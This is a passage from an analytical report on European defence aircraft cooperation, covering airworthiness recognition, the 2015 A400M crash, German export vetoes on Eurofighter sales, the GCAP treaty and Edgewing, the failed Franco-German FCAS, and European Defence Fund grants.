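Robinson, who worked for the British authority, reported that the companies had used these powers for six changes since February. He expected them to eventually do so about 70 times a year. Italy and Spain had also accepted Britain's test and certification evidence for a larger upgrade. These results are modest, but replacing an obsolete component no longer had to wait for four governments. The risk is that a company could wrongly classify a change as minor and then approve it itself.

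Recognition does not oblige a state to accept everything. Robinson warned that recognition was no "silver bullet", because each authority still needs enough assurance of its own. Martin Clark, the British authority's technical director, said in AEROSPACE's *Harmonising airworthiness* (2015) that Britain could use American evidence for aircraft bought from the United States if the underlying requirements were acceptable and the RAF would use the aircraft in much the same way. Britain would still have to examine any differences in British equipment, gaps in the American evidence and safety requirements specific to Britain.

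States can also limit recognition to particular aircraft and documents. For example, a table from the Italian Ministry of Defence (2026) shows that Italy accepts the certificates that selected RAF maintenance organisations issue to release an F-35 to fly after maintenance.

### The crash near Seville

On 9 May 2015 an A400M built for Turkey crashed near Seville a few minutes into a test flight, killing four people. Air forces then had 12 A400Ms in service, and their governments had to decide what to do before anyone knew the cause.

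| State | Aircraft in service | Response | Flights resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | Priority flights only | Never fully stopped |
| United Kingdom | 2 | Grounded | 16 June |
| Turkey | 2 | Grounded | 17 June |
| Germany | 1 | Grounded | 14 July |
| Malaysia | 1 | Grounded | |

Half the fleet was therefore grounded. France, which owned the other half, saw no reason to do the same, according to DW, but the NZ Herald (2015) reports that it allowed only priority flights in operations already under way. Spain had no A400M in service, and its defence minister warned other countries against "hasty conclusions", according to Agence France-Presse's *Britain, Germany and Turkey ground A400 military planes* (2015). But the Spanish military authorities were responsible for flights from the Seville factory, and on 12 May they suspended flights by production aircraft awaiting delivery, though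 Airbus kept assembling new ones.

Airbus found that its staff had installed engine control software incorrectly during final assembly, leaving the computers on three of the four engines without data they needed to interpret torque readings. After take-off, those engines stuck at high power and stopped responding normally to the crew. Airbus had asked operators on 19 May to check the engine control units on their own aircraft. The RAF resumed flying after it had checked its aircraft and introduced extra procedures. Germany waited four weeks longer, but the delay had little effect because its only A400M was still with a test team.

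France and Britain may have agreed about the danger but differed on whether to accept it. Pittini and Kourousis point out that a military operator may knowingly accept a risk that a civil one would not, if the mission is important enough. France was using its aircraft in operations, and Britain may have had less to lose by waiting. A single authority would have had to impose one decision on both countries or grant France an exception.

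The seven states' review of the design could not have prevented the assembly mistake. A type certificate covers the design, but this fault arose while an individual aircraft was being prepared, and factory controls and pre-delivery checks are meant to catch such faults. Reviewers could still reasonably ask whether the design should have allowed an aircraft to take off without the data.

### Duplicated work and independent judgement

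The European Defence Agency claims that common certification procedures could save at least 10 per cent of development costs in joint programmes and cut their duration by up to half. These figures come from a study the agency initiated, and Defence Online attributes what appears to be the same study to the helicopter maker Eurocopter. Manufacturers know what repeated reviews cost them, but they also benefit from having fewer. Halving the duration seems very optimistic, because much of the delay to the Eurofighter and the A400M was technical, and common military rules would have done little to reduce it.

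Repeated review is most useful when the reviewers work independently. Suppose each misses one serious design flaw in ten. If two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one flaw in a hundred. But if they rely on the same faulty test report, the second review may add almost nothing. Two authorities that question the manufacturer's tests therefore provide more protection than four that all approve its summary of them.

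The partners could have one authority lead the review of each system, a second challenge it, and the others accept the result. This would save staff, which Robinson says authorities are short of, and keep some independence. The partners would need a clear record of who had checked what, or each authority might assume that another had examined the difficult part.

Pittini and Kourousis would go further and create a joint European organisation with the power to audit national authorities. States certify their own compliance with the EMARs, and other states check it only when they want mutual recognition. Clark thought a central regulator would be "wholly inappropriate" for reasons of sovereignty. But a joint body could inspect the national authorities and publish its findings without taking over their right to ground an aircraft or let it fly.

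## Export vetoes by one partner state

Britain led the sales of Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia and Turkey, but German, Italian and Spanish firms make most of each aircraft. Those firms need export licences from their own governments, so any of the three governments can stop a British sale by refusing a licence, even if the other partners want it. Germany blocked new Eurofighters for Saudi Arabia for more than five years and agreed to the Turkish sale only in July 2025.

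### How one licence stops a whole aircraft

BAE Systems assembles Saudi Eurofighters in Britain from parts made in all four countries. The German authorities might license the export of a part for an RAF aircraft but refuse to license the same part for a Saudi one. Without that part, BAE Systems cannot finish the aircraft, because most components are made in only one of the four countries.

In the Bundestag's *Deutsche Rüstungsdeals mit Saudi-Arabien und anderen am Jemen- oder Libyenkrieg beteiligten Staaten* (2023), opposition deputies summarised the German government's legal view that a permit to manufacture a weapon of war does not determine whether it may be exported, and that no firm has a right to a permit. On this view, a supplier that has made Eurofighter parts for twenty years still has no right to an export licence for a new customer.

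Germany still controls the export of a part after it has reached another country. In 2022 Britain needed German consent to send 60 rounds of 27 mm ammunition to Qatar, and Italy needed it for four combat aircraft parts worth €28,094. A foreign air force therefore depends on the partner governments for spares as long as it flies the aircraft.

Governments can reduce the paperwork by approving destinations in advance. Britain's standing licence for the Typhoon, described in the UK Government's *Open general export licence*, lets registered firms send parts to listed countries. The government added Kuwait and Qatar to the list.

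The Eurofighter partners also agreed on export rules. In 1994 the defence minister Roger Freeman told the British Parliament that these rules were in the general MoU and that the development contracts reflected them (Hansard (1994)). During development, industry had to inform the four states before selling the aircraft to anyone else or licensing its production, and the states could forbid the deal or attach conditions.

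The first MoU, from 1986, may also have specified grounds for refusing an export. German opposition deputies, citing the broadcaster Tagesschau, wrote that the MoU let a partner block a sale on reasonable suspicion that the buyer would use the equipment for internal repression or other systematic human rights violations. The government's reply, *Europäische Rüstungskooperation und das deutsch-französische Rüstungsabkommen* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie, 2020), did not confirm this wording.

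The partners have never published the seven Eurofighter MoUs or the 14 for the Tornado, so outsiders cannot check whether they include a veto. In 2023 deputies asked the government whether the MoUs included one and whether a state that broke them had to pay compensation. The government listed the MoUs but answered neither question.

Even an MoU that forbade partner states from refusing exports could not replace an export licence, because a licensing authority has to apply its own country's law. If a state broke its promise and refused a licence, the other partners might have a good complaint but would still lack the parts.

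### Saudi Arabia

In 2017 Saudi Arabia received the last of the 72 Eurofighters from its 2007 order, which Janes estimates at £20 billion. On 9 March 2018 Britain signed a memorandum of intent to sell Saudi Arabia 48 more, according to BAE Systems' *Memorandum of Intent between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the UK* (2018).

That October, Saudi officials killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. Germany suspended arms sales to Saudi Arabia and urged other countries to do the same, but France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called this "pure demagoguery". Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked Germany to exempt the Eurofighter and the Tornado, according to Shephard's *Germany under fire for Saudi arms export ban*.

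In March 2019 Germany extended the ban for another six months but relaxed the rules somewhat for existing contracts. SLDinfo's *Germany’s Embargo on Saudi Arabia and the Limits of European Arms Cooperation* (2019) reported that the ban still slowed deliveries of parts for equipment already in service.

Germany also objected to Saudi Arabia's part in the war in Yemen. In 2021 the three parties forming the next German government agreed not to approve arms sales to countries directly involved in that war (Al Defaiya's *Germany Lifts Ban on Further Eurofighter Sale to Saudi Arabia* (2024)). But the new government still let German firms supply joint programmes, so in effect it helped to maintain the Saudi fleet while refusing to enlarge it. In the second half of December 2022 alone, it licensed €27.5 million of military goods for Saudi Arabia, all for cooperation with EU or NATO partners.

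In July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz said there would be no decision on the new Eurofighters "any time soon", according to Shephard's *Germany to postpone decision on Eurofighter sale to Saudi Arabia*. In the Bundestag's *Eurofighter-Kauf Saudi-Arabiens bei Großbritannien*, German deputies noted that the government had nevertheless approved A400Ms for the United Arab Emirates, which had also taken part in the war. The government declined to explain the difference, replying that it does not comment on pending applications. A transport aircraft is easier to justify than a fighter that drops bombs, but the coalition agreement did not distinguish between them.

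Britain reportedly considered making the aircraft without Germany. According to Aviation Week's *UK Prime Minister Lobbying Germany Over Eurofighter Sale To Saudi Arabia*, *The Times* and *Handelsblatt* wrote that a legal clause might let Britain force Germany out of the programme temporarily, so that the other partners could make the German parts. If the clause exists, the veto is not absolute, but using the clause would have been slow and expensive because the partners would have had to set up new production and probably get the replacement parts certified.

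On 7 January 2024 Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said in Israel that the country would no longer oppose the sale. Her Green party had opposed it most strongly. She argued that the Middle East had changed since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and that Saudi Arabia was now intercepting missiles that the Houthi movement in Yemen fired at Israel. She called it "an open secret" that the Saudi air force was using Eurofighters in this context.

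Pressure from the partners may also have contributed. Sven Giegold, a Green state secretary in the German economics ministry, had spoken of "enormous pressure" on Germany the previous summer. An analyst quoted in Shephard's *Sky high diplomacy* believed Britain and Italy had been pressing Berlin to lift the embargo. But Saudi Arabia had still not signed a contract when Germany changed its mind (European Security & Defence, *Berlin lifts KSA Typhoon veto*, 2024).

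### Turkey

Turkey wanted 40 Eurofighters, but Germany at first blocked the sale because of tensions between Turkey and Greece, according to Bloomberg's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025). In October 2024, Chancellor Olaf Scholz defended arms exports to Turkey, citing its NATO membership. But in April 2025, *Handelsblatt* reported that his outgoing government had blocked the sale of about three dozen Eurofighters after the arrest of the Turkish opposition leader Ekrem İmamoğlu. Officials reportedly called the arrest an "assault on Turkish democracy" (Defence Industry Europe's *Germany blocks Eurofighter jet sale to Turkey amid political concerns*).

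The *Handelsblatt* report relied on unnamed sources. To Vima's *Germany’s veto on fighter jets to Turkey raises more questions* warned that people with a political interest often leak selectively in such cases.

On 23 July 2025, the German government under its new chancellor, Friedrich Merz, announced that it had approved the export of the 40 aircraft. It confirmed this to Turkey in writing, according to Turkish Minute's *UK, Germany clear path for Turkey to acquire Eurofighter jets* (2025). Britain and Turkey signed a memorandum of understanding in Istanbul the same day, ahead of a contract (Jennings, *Türkiye signs MOU with UK for procurement of Eurofighters*). By December, the British government had listed Turkey among its recent "huge export deals" in *Boost for defence businesses and European cooperation*.

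If the *Handelsblatt* report was correct, Germany refused and then consented 14 weeks later, with a change of government in between. Britain and BAE Systems could hardly have planned production around either decision.

### What the refusals cost

Estimates of the delayed Saudi order's value range from just over £5 billion (Aviation Week) to £10 billion (SLDinfo, 2019). At the 2025 production rate, the order's 48 aircraft would have taken the Eurofighter factories four years to build. Under the partners' production shares, German firms would have done work equivalent to building about 14 aircraft, and firms in the other three countries would have done the equivalent of about 34.

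Germany's refusal therefore put work at risk in its own factories as well as its partners'. Michael Schoellhorn, who ran Airbus's defence business and the German aerospace association, wanted Berlin to align its policy with that of the other Eurofighter states (Aviation Week's *German Government No Longer Opposing British Sale Of Eurofighters To Saudi Arabia*). His company would have benefited from the sale, but that interest also shows that the refusal hurt German industry.

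The delay had other causes besides the veto. Times Aerospace's *Germany stalls Saudi Typhoons* adds that the Saudi air force had its own demands for the new aircraft's equipment. Saudi Arabia could have signed soon after Germany lifted its objection in January 2024, but it had been talking to France about the Rafale, which needs only French consent for export.

RAND's *Lessons for Industrial Resilience* (2024) argued that the partners' different approaches to export control made the Typhoon harder to sell in an already competitive market. It also argued that American support for selling F-16s to Turkey would probably disappoint the Eurofighter states. Turkey later bought the Typhoon after a long wait for German consent, so such a delay does not always lose the customer.

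### From a Franco-German understanding to a four-state treaty

France and Germany tried to settle this problem long before the Eurofighter, when their defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, reached an understanding on exporting jointly built war material in December 1971 and February 1972 (B2's *Les accords Debré-Schmidt sur les exportations de matériels militaires produits en commun*, 2019). But nearly half a century later, French officials said either country could still block an export if it objected to the buyer, according to Shephard's *France, Germany break impasse on arms exports*.

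By then the two governments were planning another joint fighter. Eric Trappier, who headed both Dassault and the French aerospace association, wanted them to harmonise their export approvals (Tran, 2019, *Reworking the Franco-German Arms Export Policies*). German chancellor Angela Merkel also argued that joint fighters and tanks required common rules. Florian Post, a deputy from the Social Democrats, her coalition partner, told DW that such rules must not override the coalition's agreement on arms exports.

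France and Germany reached a new agreement in 2019, and on 17 September 2021 they and Spain signed the wider Agreement on Defence Export Controls. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2023), it entered into force on 9 June 2022, and Britain joined on 5 December 2025, with effect from the same day. Italy is not a party, so the treaty covers only three of the four Eurofighter states.

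The text in the UK Government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025) sets out three sets of rules.

| Article | What it covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint government programmes | A state may object only if the export compromises its direct interests or national security |
| 2 | Joint industrial projects that the governments concerned have recognised | The same limit on objections |
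| 3 | Other parts, worth less than 20 per cent of the final system | The supplying state must license them without delay, with the same exception |

Under Article 1, a state planning an export must inform its partners well before formal negotiations begin. A partner that intends to object must tell the others within two months of learning of the proposal. The governments must then hold high-level consultations, and the objecting state must "make every effort to propose alternative solutions".

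Article 3 covers smaller suppliers. If a French company exports an armoured vehicle worth €10 million that contains €1.5 million of German parts, Germany's share is 15 per cent, so it must license the parts without delay unless it can invoke the exception. If the parts were worth €2.5 million, Germany could follow its ordinary procedure. The value of the vehicle excludes spares, training, maintenance and repairs.

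For parts below the limit, the exporting state alone judges whether the sale complies with the international commitments of all the states concerned. The supplying state cannot ask for a certificate naming the final user. It therefore gives up much of its influence over where these parts end up.

An annex excludes the most sensitive goods from this easier procedure, however small their share of the value:

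- machine guns, larger guns and their ammunition;
- bombs, missiles and torpedoes;
- chassis and turrets for battle tanks;
- engines for crewed military aircraft and complete airframes for combat aircraft.

Joint government programmes come under Article 1, so Article 3 would not apply to the Eurofighter's own parts, even those from Spain, which has only 14 per cent of the production work. According to the UK Government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026), such programmes can include existing ones based on an MoU, and the UK defence ministry decides which qualify on its side. The Eurofighter appears to fit this description, at least for dealings between Britain, Germany and Spain.

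### How much of the veto is left?

The treaty restricts the reasons for a veto, but national authorities still decide whether to grant a licence. It does not define "direct interests" or provide for an arbitrator, and any party can withdraw with six months' notice. Britain still judges every application by its own criteria, and the UK Government (2025) describes the treaty as creating only an "expectation" that states will look favourably on joint exports.

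Germany has also avoided saying what its direct interests are. Deputies asked whether Germany could use the exception in the earlier Franco-German agreement when it suspected a buyer would use the weapons for repression. The government replied in 2020 that it would decide case by case.

Britain had not yet joined the treaty when Germany refused the Saudi and Turkish sales, so the treaty did not apply between the two countries. If it had applied, Germany could have argued that selling fighters to Turkey affected its direct interests, because Greece is its ally in NATO and the European Union. Making the same argument about the Saudi sale, based on Khashoggi's murder or the war in Yemen, would have been harder. Britain would have learned of an objection within two months, but if Germany had maintained it, BAE Systems would still not have received the German parts.

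### A democratic check and a reason to avoid partners

A country that makes a weapon, or only parts of it, shares some responsibility for how customers use it. If Britain alone had decided on the Saudi sale, German firms would have helped build fighters for a country that Germany's elected government had chosen not to arm. The veto lets voters in each partner state influence who receives the weapons their country helps make. The German government told the Bundestag that respect for human rights in the receiving country is a prominent factor in its export decisions.

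But the Bundestag has limited control. Following a 2014 constitutional court ruling, the government tells it about export approvals only once they are final. German peace researchers at PRIF (2020) called parliamentary scrutiny limited and supported a law that would let courts review export decisions. For now, German voters influence the veto mainly by electing a different government.

Partners object that they have to live with the results of German elections in which they cannot vote. France's ambassador to Germany, Anne-Marie Descôtes, argued that the German system was more unpredictable than restrictive, because it followed domestic politics. Some applications took more than a year, she wrote, and companies lost contracts or paid penalties for late delivery, so more and more of them were choosing "German-free" designs. The German government rejected the charge of unpredictability, but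 its changes of position on Saudi Arabia and Turkey support her argument.

It is harder to establish how many companies avoid German parts. France also had an interest in the argument, since French suppliers would presumably provide some of the replacement parts. Deputies asked the German government whether the same trend explained France's wish to develop the next joint fighter largely under its own control, but the government said it knew of no such connection.

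If companies do avoid German parts, they are most likely to do so when designing a new weapon, because choosing another supplier is fairly cheap at that stage. Replacing a certified component in the Eurofighter would be expensive. A government that uses its veto may therefore keep its place in the current programme but lose work in the next one.

Partners could agree on acceptable buyers before they divide the work, so that each knows the risk of relying on the others, but each state would still need a way to change its decision later. A list made in 2007 would probably have included Saudi Arabia, and the partners could not have anticipated the war in Yemen or Khashoggi's murder.

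A partner state could keep its right to veto exports but compensate its partners for lost work, up to an agreed ceiling. Eurofighter had a similar rule, under which a state leaving development had to cover certain costs. Compensation would make governments think harder before refusing a sale for short-term political reasons, and firms would bear less of the risk. Some parliaments would find it hard to accept paying partners for the loss of arms sales that they themselves opposed.

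## GCAP and Edgewing: a new government organisation and a joint venture company

Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in 2022 to develop a stealth fighter. The aircraft is due to enter service in 2035 and will replace the Typhoon in Britain and Italy and the F-2 in Japan, according to UA.News' *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm GCAP participation*. The three governments kept the basic Eurofighter arrangement, in which an international agency contracts a company owned by national firms. But they set up the agency under its own treaty and made the company responsible for the design.

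The GCAP treaty does not mention the Eurofighter. But Britain and Italy had been partners in that aircraft for decades, and several of the changes address problems they had experienced with it.

| | Eurofighter | GCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | NETMA, an agency inside NATO | GIGO, an organisation with its own treaty |
| Prime contractor | Eurofighter GmbH, with shares of 46, 33 and 21 per cent | Edgewing, with three equal shares |
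| Who designs the aircraft | The owner firms, which the company coordinates | Edgewing |
| Engine | The agency buys it under a separate contract | Edgewing is due to contract an engine consortium |
| Exports | National licences and unpublished MoUs | National licences and a treaty duty to support partners' sales |

### A treaty for one aircraft

The three governments signed the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) in Tokyo on 14 December 2023. The treaty created the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO), which, like OCCAR, can sign contracts and go to court in its own name. GIGO consists of a Steering Committee and the GCAP Agency. Each state has the same number of representatives on the committee, whose chair rotates. The agency manages the programme under the committee's direction, from design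 until the last aircraft is scrapped.

Under Article 13, the Agency negotiates, signs and manages the contracts with industry. This could shorten delays like those on the Eurofighter upgrades, where NETMA could sign only once four ministries had agreed. But the same article lets the states decide which contracts the committee must approve first. If they require approval for every upgrade, the delays may be little shorter.

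The treaty requires unanimity for some decisions, such as opening negotiations with a possible new partner, admitting it, amending the treaty or dissolving GIGO. It leaves the committee's other voting rules to a "further arrangement" between the national authorities, so the treaty alone does not settle whether one state can hold up a change that the other two want. But three governments with equal representation probably did not agree to let two of them outvote the third on expensive decisions.

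Article 12 lets the Agency place contracts on behalf of only one or two of the states at their request. Britain and Germany have bought national versions of the Eurofighter through NETMA, but the GCAP partners have provided for such purchases from the start. A state with an urgent need should therefore have a clear way to pay for its own changes to the aircraft. The partners will still have to pay to maintain and test several versions.

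The committee elects the Agency's chief executive, and the first is Masami Oka of Japan. The chief executive and directors must come from different partner states, with a balance between them. The treaty forbids governments to influence the staff in their duties, but it also says that most of the staff will be government officials and reserves the key posts for them, so the staff may be no more independent than NETMA's secondees. The Agency must appoint competent people while taking account of what each state contributes, so states still have claims to posts.

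Funding has changed least. Every year the Agency submits a budget and longer-term financial plans to the committee. The plans may show a funding gap in advance, but they do not oblige a parliament to fill it. The programme also proceeds in phases, so the states can approve one phase without paying for the next.

A state that wants to leave must consult its partners and then give notice, which normally takes effect after 12 months. It must meet its commitments until then. The GCAP states define these commitments in a separate arrangement, which may be as strict as the Eurofighter's exit clause, but the treaty alone binds them less tightly.

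### Exports under the GCAP treaty

When one GCAP state plans to export the aircraft, its partners must support the plan "to the maximum extent possible", subject to their own laws and national security interests. If any of them has concerns, the governments must begin high-level consultations without undue delay. The Agency will run a common procedure for exports, as far as national laws permit.

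These rules should make it harder for a government to leave a partner's request unanswered for years. But they do not remove the veto, because each state still decides on its own licences. The export agreement that Britain joined in 2025 gives a partner two months to announce an objection, whereas the GCAP treaty sets no deadline. The treaty also does not provide for an arbitrator. Article 57 leaves disputes between the states to consultation, which could fail as it did over the Saudi Eurofighters.

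### A company that owns the design

In December 2024 the industrial partners agreed to form a joint company. BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement (JAIEC) each hold a third, according to Janes. They launched it as Edgewing on 20 June 2025. Forecast International's *Industry Partners Establish Edgewing as GCAP Design Authority* (2025) reports that Marco Zoff, who had run Leonardo's aircraft division, became chief executive.

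Edgewing is responsible for designing and developing the fighter and will remain its design authority for the aircraft's life. A design authority answers for the whole design and controls changes to it. The fighter's life is expected to extend beyond 2070, according to Leonardo's *Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) marks major milestone* (2025). Liguria Business Journal's *Leonardo, primo contratto congiunto per il Global Combat Air Programme (Gcap)* (2026) reports that Edgewing's own staff will work on aeronautical engineering, airworthiness and certification.

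This is the most important difference from Eurofighter GmbH, which could not settle the dispute over the flight control software. If two GCAP suppliers blame each other for a fault, Edgewing should have people who can examine the design and decide who must change what. How well this works will depend on whether the parent firms send Edgewing their best engineers, and whether those engineers can rule against a former employer they may return to.

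Edgewing is also expected to award contracts to two more groups of British, Italian and Japanese firms, one for the electronics and one for the engines. The Agency should then not have to make sure that the engine fits the airframe, a task that falls to NETMA on Eurofighter. But Airbus Military was also responsible for the A400M's engine, and that engine was still delivered late.

The parent firms own the factories, so Edgewing will presumably subcontract production and assembly to them. It would then have the same difficulty as Eurofighter GmbH in penalising a subcontractor that is also an owner. Any two owners together hold a majority, so they could in principle discipline the third, unless the firms have agreed that important decisions require the consent of all three.

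Equal ownership also gives each country a reason to expect an equal share of the valuable work. The GCAP treaty contains neither juste retour nor OCCAR's global balance, which leaves room to award work on merit. But Sözcü's *Avrupa'da işler karıştı* reports that, in the view of the Airbus works council at Manching, the three industries had divided the work among themselves by late 2026. The council was arguing against German membership, so it had a reason to present the division as final.

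The Agency and Edgewing share a headquarters building in Reading, which a British minister opened in July 2025. Their staff can ask each other questions in person instead of sending them to another country. Sharing a building does not prevent a late budget in one of the capitals, however, and this happened within a year.

### The British money arrives late

Until April 2026, each government paid for its part of the work under a national contract. The Agency then gave Edgewing the first joint contract, worth £686 million, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing wins £686m contract for design and development of GCAP*. It was a three-month stopgap. Britain had not yet decided how much it could spend, because generals and politicians were still arguing over its Defence Investment Plan, which had been due in 2025.

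The stopgap contract was to expire on 30 June. That day Britain published its defence plan, which committed £8.6 billion to GCAP over four years (Kington, 2026, *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*). This was more than the £6 billion the analyst Francis Tusa had expected. Three days later the Agency signed a second contract with Edgewing, worth £4.6 billion over 18 months.

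Britain had kept its partners waiting for about nine months, according to *UK, Italy And Japan Seal £4.6 Billion Contract With Edgewing* (Indian Defense News, 2026). Tusa had heard that Japan's prime minister threatened to cancel a visit to Britain and see the French instead. That is hearsay, but *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) also describes Japanese criticism of the delay.

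In 1995 the Eurofighter partners had to wait for the Bundestag in much the same way. Having a treaty organisation and a joint company did not prevent the delay, because neither can spend money that a government has not approved. The partners kept the work going with a short contract, which was cheaper than letting the design teams disperse.

The same problem could return soon. The 18-month contract runs out around the start of 2028, and the three governments will then have to agree on more money. Britain's plan is not secure either. According to Tusa, the defence ministry wanted £28 billion for all its needs and received £15 billion, of which the government still had to find £4.7 billion. The ministry must also save £10.7 billion.

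The two joint contracts total about £5.3 billion. They cover the concept and assessment phase and some of the detailed design, so they are a poor guide to the price of a finished aircraft. Indian Defense News gives the partners' shared costs only as tens of billions of dollars. A more precise figure would depend on how many aircraft each state orders.

The timetable is ambitious. The first Eurofighter deliveries came 17 years after the company was founded, but Edgewing has only ten years between its launch and the 2035 target. Edgewing starts with work the three countries had already done separately, and it may also benefit from better design software. Even so, a nine-month delay at this stage uses up time the engineers are likely to need later.

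### Dassault, Airbus and the fighter they could not share

France and Germany began a rival project, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), in 2017, and Spain later joined. It was to combine a new fighter with drones and a secure network called the combat cloud, at a cost of more than €100 billion. The fighter was supposed to replace the French Rafale and the German Eurofighter from 2040. In June 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, gave up on building the fighter together (*Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, by Rinke (2026)).

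Dassault represented France, while Airbus represented Germany and Spain. Dassault wanted to lead the work on the fighter and do a larger share of it. Singsit (2026), in *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*, reports that Dassault wanted the lead partly to protect its technology. The company could reasonably fear that sharing its methods would strengthen a competitor. The Eurofighter's flight control software showed that there is also a good engineering argument for a single leader.

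Airbus wanted both firms to share in decisions and have access to the technology, according to LiFO's *Γαλλία και Γερμανία εγκαταλείπουν το σχέδιο για το ευρωπαϊκό μαχητικό του μέλλοντος*. The German side pointed to existing agreements that promised the companies equal involvement, as bluewin's *Franco-German fighter jet project fails* (2026) reports. It also worried more broadly that Germany would pay for a fighter without learning how to design one. A country that accepts this for one generation of fighter will probably be even less able to lead the next.

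Each firm could therefore defend its position, and neither needed the other enough to give way. Governments appointed two mediators in March 2026, and Merz reportedly tried to persuade Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, in person. German officials later blamed Trappier for refusing to treat Airbus as an equal, according to Világgazdaság's *Merznek nem tetszett, hogy csak kispados, sértődés lett a vége* (2026). This is the German account, and Dassault could answer that Airbus refused to follow the firm with more experience of designing a whole fighter.

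The two countries also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither. Germany suggested building two aircraft within one programme, but France refused. Disagreements over carrier capability and leadership had already divided France from the Eurofighter partners in 1985.

It is hard to say which disagreement ended the project. If the air forces had wanted the same fighter, the governments might have pushed the firms harder to compromise. But agreeing on the requirements would not have decided who could approve the design or use the resulting technology. Political support at the highest level kept the talks going for years but did not settle either question.

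GCAP's founders avoided making one firm work under another by giving the design work to a company that the three partner firms own equally. The Franco-German project tried to divide authority between two existing firms. This suggests that a joint company is a better way to bring rivals together, but GCAP has also had a somewhat easier task so far. Its partners have not had to reconcile a carrier aircraft with a land-based one, and most of the difficult engineering and any arguments over production are still to come.

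France and Germany intend to continue with the combat cloud. Dassault is now developing a French fighter, while Airbus wants to build one for Germany and Spain and is looking for partners.

### Whether to let Germany in

The collapse of FCAS made Germany the most important candidate to join GCAP. In June 2026 Lorenzo Mariani, Leonardo's new chief executive, said a new partner would bring money and know-how, but warned about timing (Kington (2026), in *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing*). On a visit to Berlin in October, Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signalled that he was open to a German role.

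In November, the *Financial Times* reported that Guido Crosetto, the Italian defence minister who had signed the GCAP treaty three years earlier, opposed giving Germany an equal role. According to Mediafax's summary of the report, *Italia se opune planurilor Germaniei de a participa la dezvoltarea unui avion*, he suggested making Germany an observer, like Canada, with no part in the design. Italian and Japanese officials feared that a fourth partner would delay the aircraft and take contracts from their own firms. A German official called observer status "unacceptable".

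Italy called the report completely misleading. It said it had always supported German participation and had proposed observer status as a first step, so that Germany could exchange information with the partners and join fully later without disrupting the timetable (Sfrijan (2026), in *Avionul de luptă al viitorului*). The two accounts are partly compatible, because Italy could sincerely want German money and orders but prefer that Germany join only after the design work has been divided.

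The founders could lose by admitting Germany. If Edgewing kept equal shares, a fourth owner would reduce each founder's share from a third to a quarter. Germany's orders might add enough production work to make up for this, but the firms would still have only one wing design and one radar design to divide among them. Admitting Germany would also bring in the government that blocked Eurofighter sales to Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and Saudi Arabia has also shown interest in GCAP.

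Germany has not decided whether to join GCAP. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) describes a defence ministry paper that reportedly favours building a fighter with Sweden and Spain instead. On 23 November the Airbus works council at Manching urged the government to reject GCAP and start a national design that other countries could join. The council thought a prototype could fly by 2032, but it represents workers who would benefit from building the aircraft.

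A week later, in Rome, Merz called GCAP one of two alternatives, according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026). He and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, asked their defence ministers to explore solutions with industry. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision by the end of March 2027, as aero.de's *Pistorius* (2026) reports. By then half of GCAP's current 18-month contract will have run, and German engineers will have less left to design unless the founders reopen work they have already done.

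## European Union money for cross-border consortia

NETMA, OCCAR and GIGO contract firms on behalf of governments that want to buy an aircraft. The European Union instead uses grants to make national firms work together. Its executive, the European Commission, offers the grants for defence research and development, and firms form their own consortia to apply. The Commission does not take delivery of the product, and a consortium can finish its project without any government buying the result.

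The Commission gives grants partly because the Union's treaties leave it few other options. The European Court of Auditors explains in *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026) that the Union budget cannot pay for military operations but can support the defence industry. Bora adds in *Isomorphic Spillover and Its Limits* (2026) that the Commission has no authority over defence planning. National governments decide which threats matter and which weapons they need, so the Commission can help firms develop a tank but cannot decide that any army needs it.

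Most of this research money comes from the European Defence Fund, which runs from 2021 to 2027. The amended text of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) gives it €9.45 billion, a third for research and two thirds for development. The European Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail* still gives a lower figure of nearly €7.3 billion. By either figure, OCCAR handles about as much money in one year as the Fund does in seven.

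### From a call to a grant agreement

Every year the Commission drafts a work programme listing the topics it will fund, and the member states approve it by qualified majority. The 2026 programme has €1 billion for 31 topics. Half of the money is for major equipment, including a battle tank, a rocket launcher and a missile interceptor.

Firms then look for partners. A consortium normally needs at least three eligible firms or institutes in three different countries, and at least three members must be independent of one another. For example, Airbus's German and Spanish branches could not qualify with Leonardo alone, because they have the same owner. If Indra of Spain joined them, the consortium would have three independent members in three countries.

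The consortium's members sign an agreement among themselves and appoint a coordinator as the main point of contact with the Commission. They do not have to set up a jointly owned company like Eurofighter GmbH, which makes a consortium easier to form and dissolve. However, unlike a prime contractor, the coordinator is not responsible for a whole product.

Members must be based in the Union or an associated country, which now means Norway or Ukraine, and must have their management and the facilities they use for the project there. A firm under foreign control can take part only if its host government approves guarantees that the owner will not obstruct the work, see sensitive information or take the results abroad. For example, a German subsidiary of Rolls-Royce would need Germany to approve such guarantees. The same rules apply to the main subcontractors.

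British firms can cooperate on a project but cannot charge their costs to the Fund. This makes the Fund a poor match for partnerships like the Eurofighter, in which British industry has 37 per cent of the production work. Governments can admit any country they trust by signing an MoU, but a consortium that wants Union money has to follow the Union's rules on who can join.

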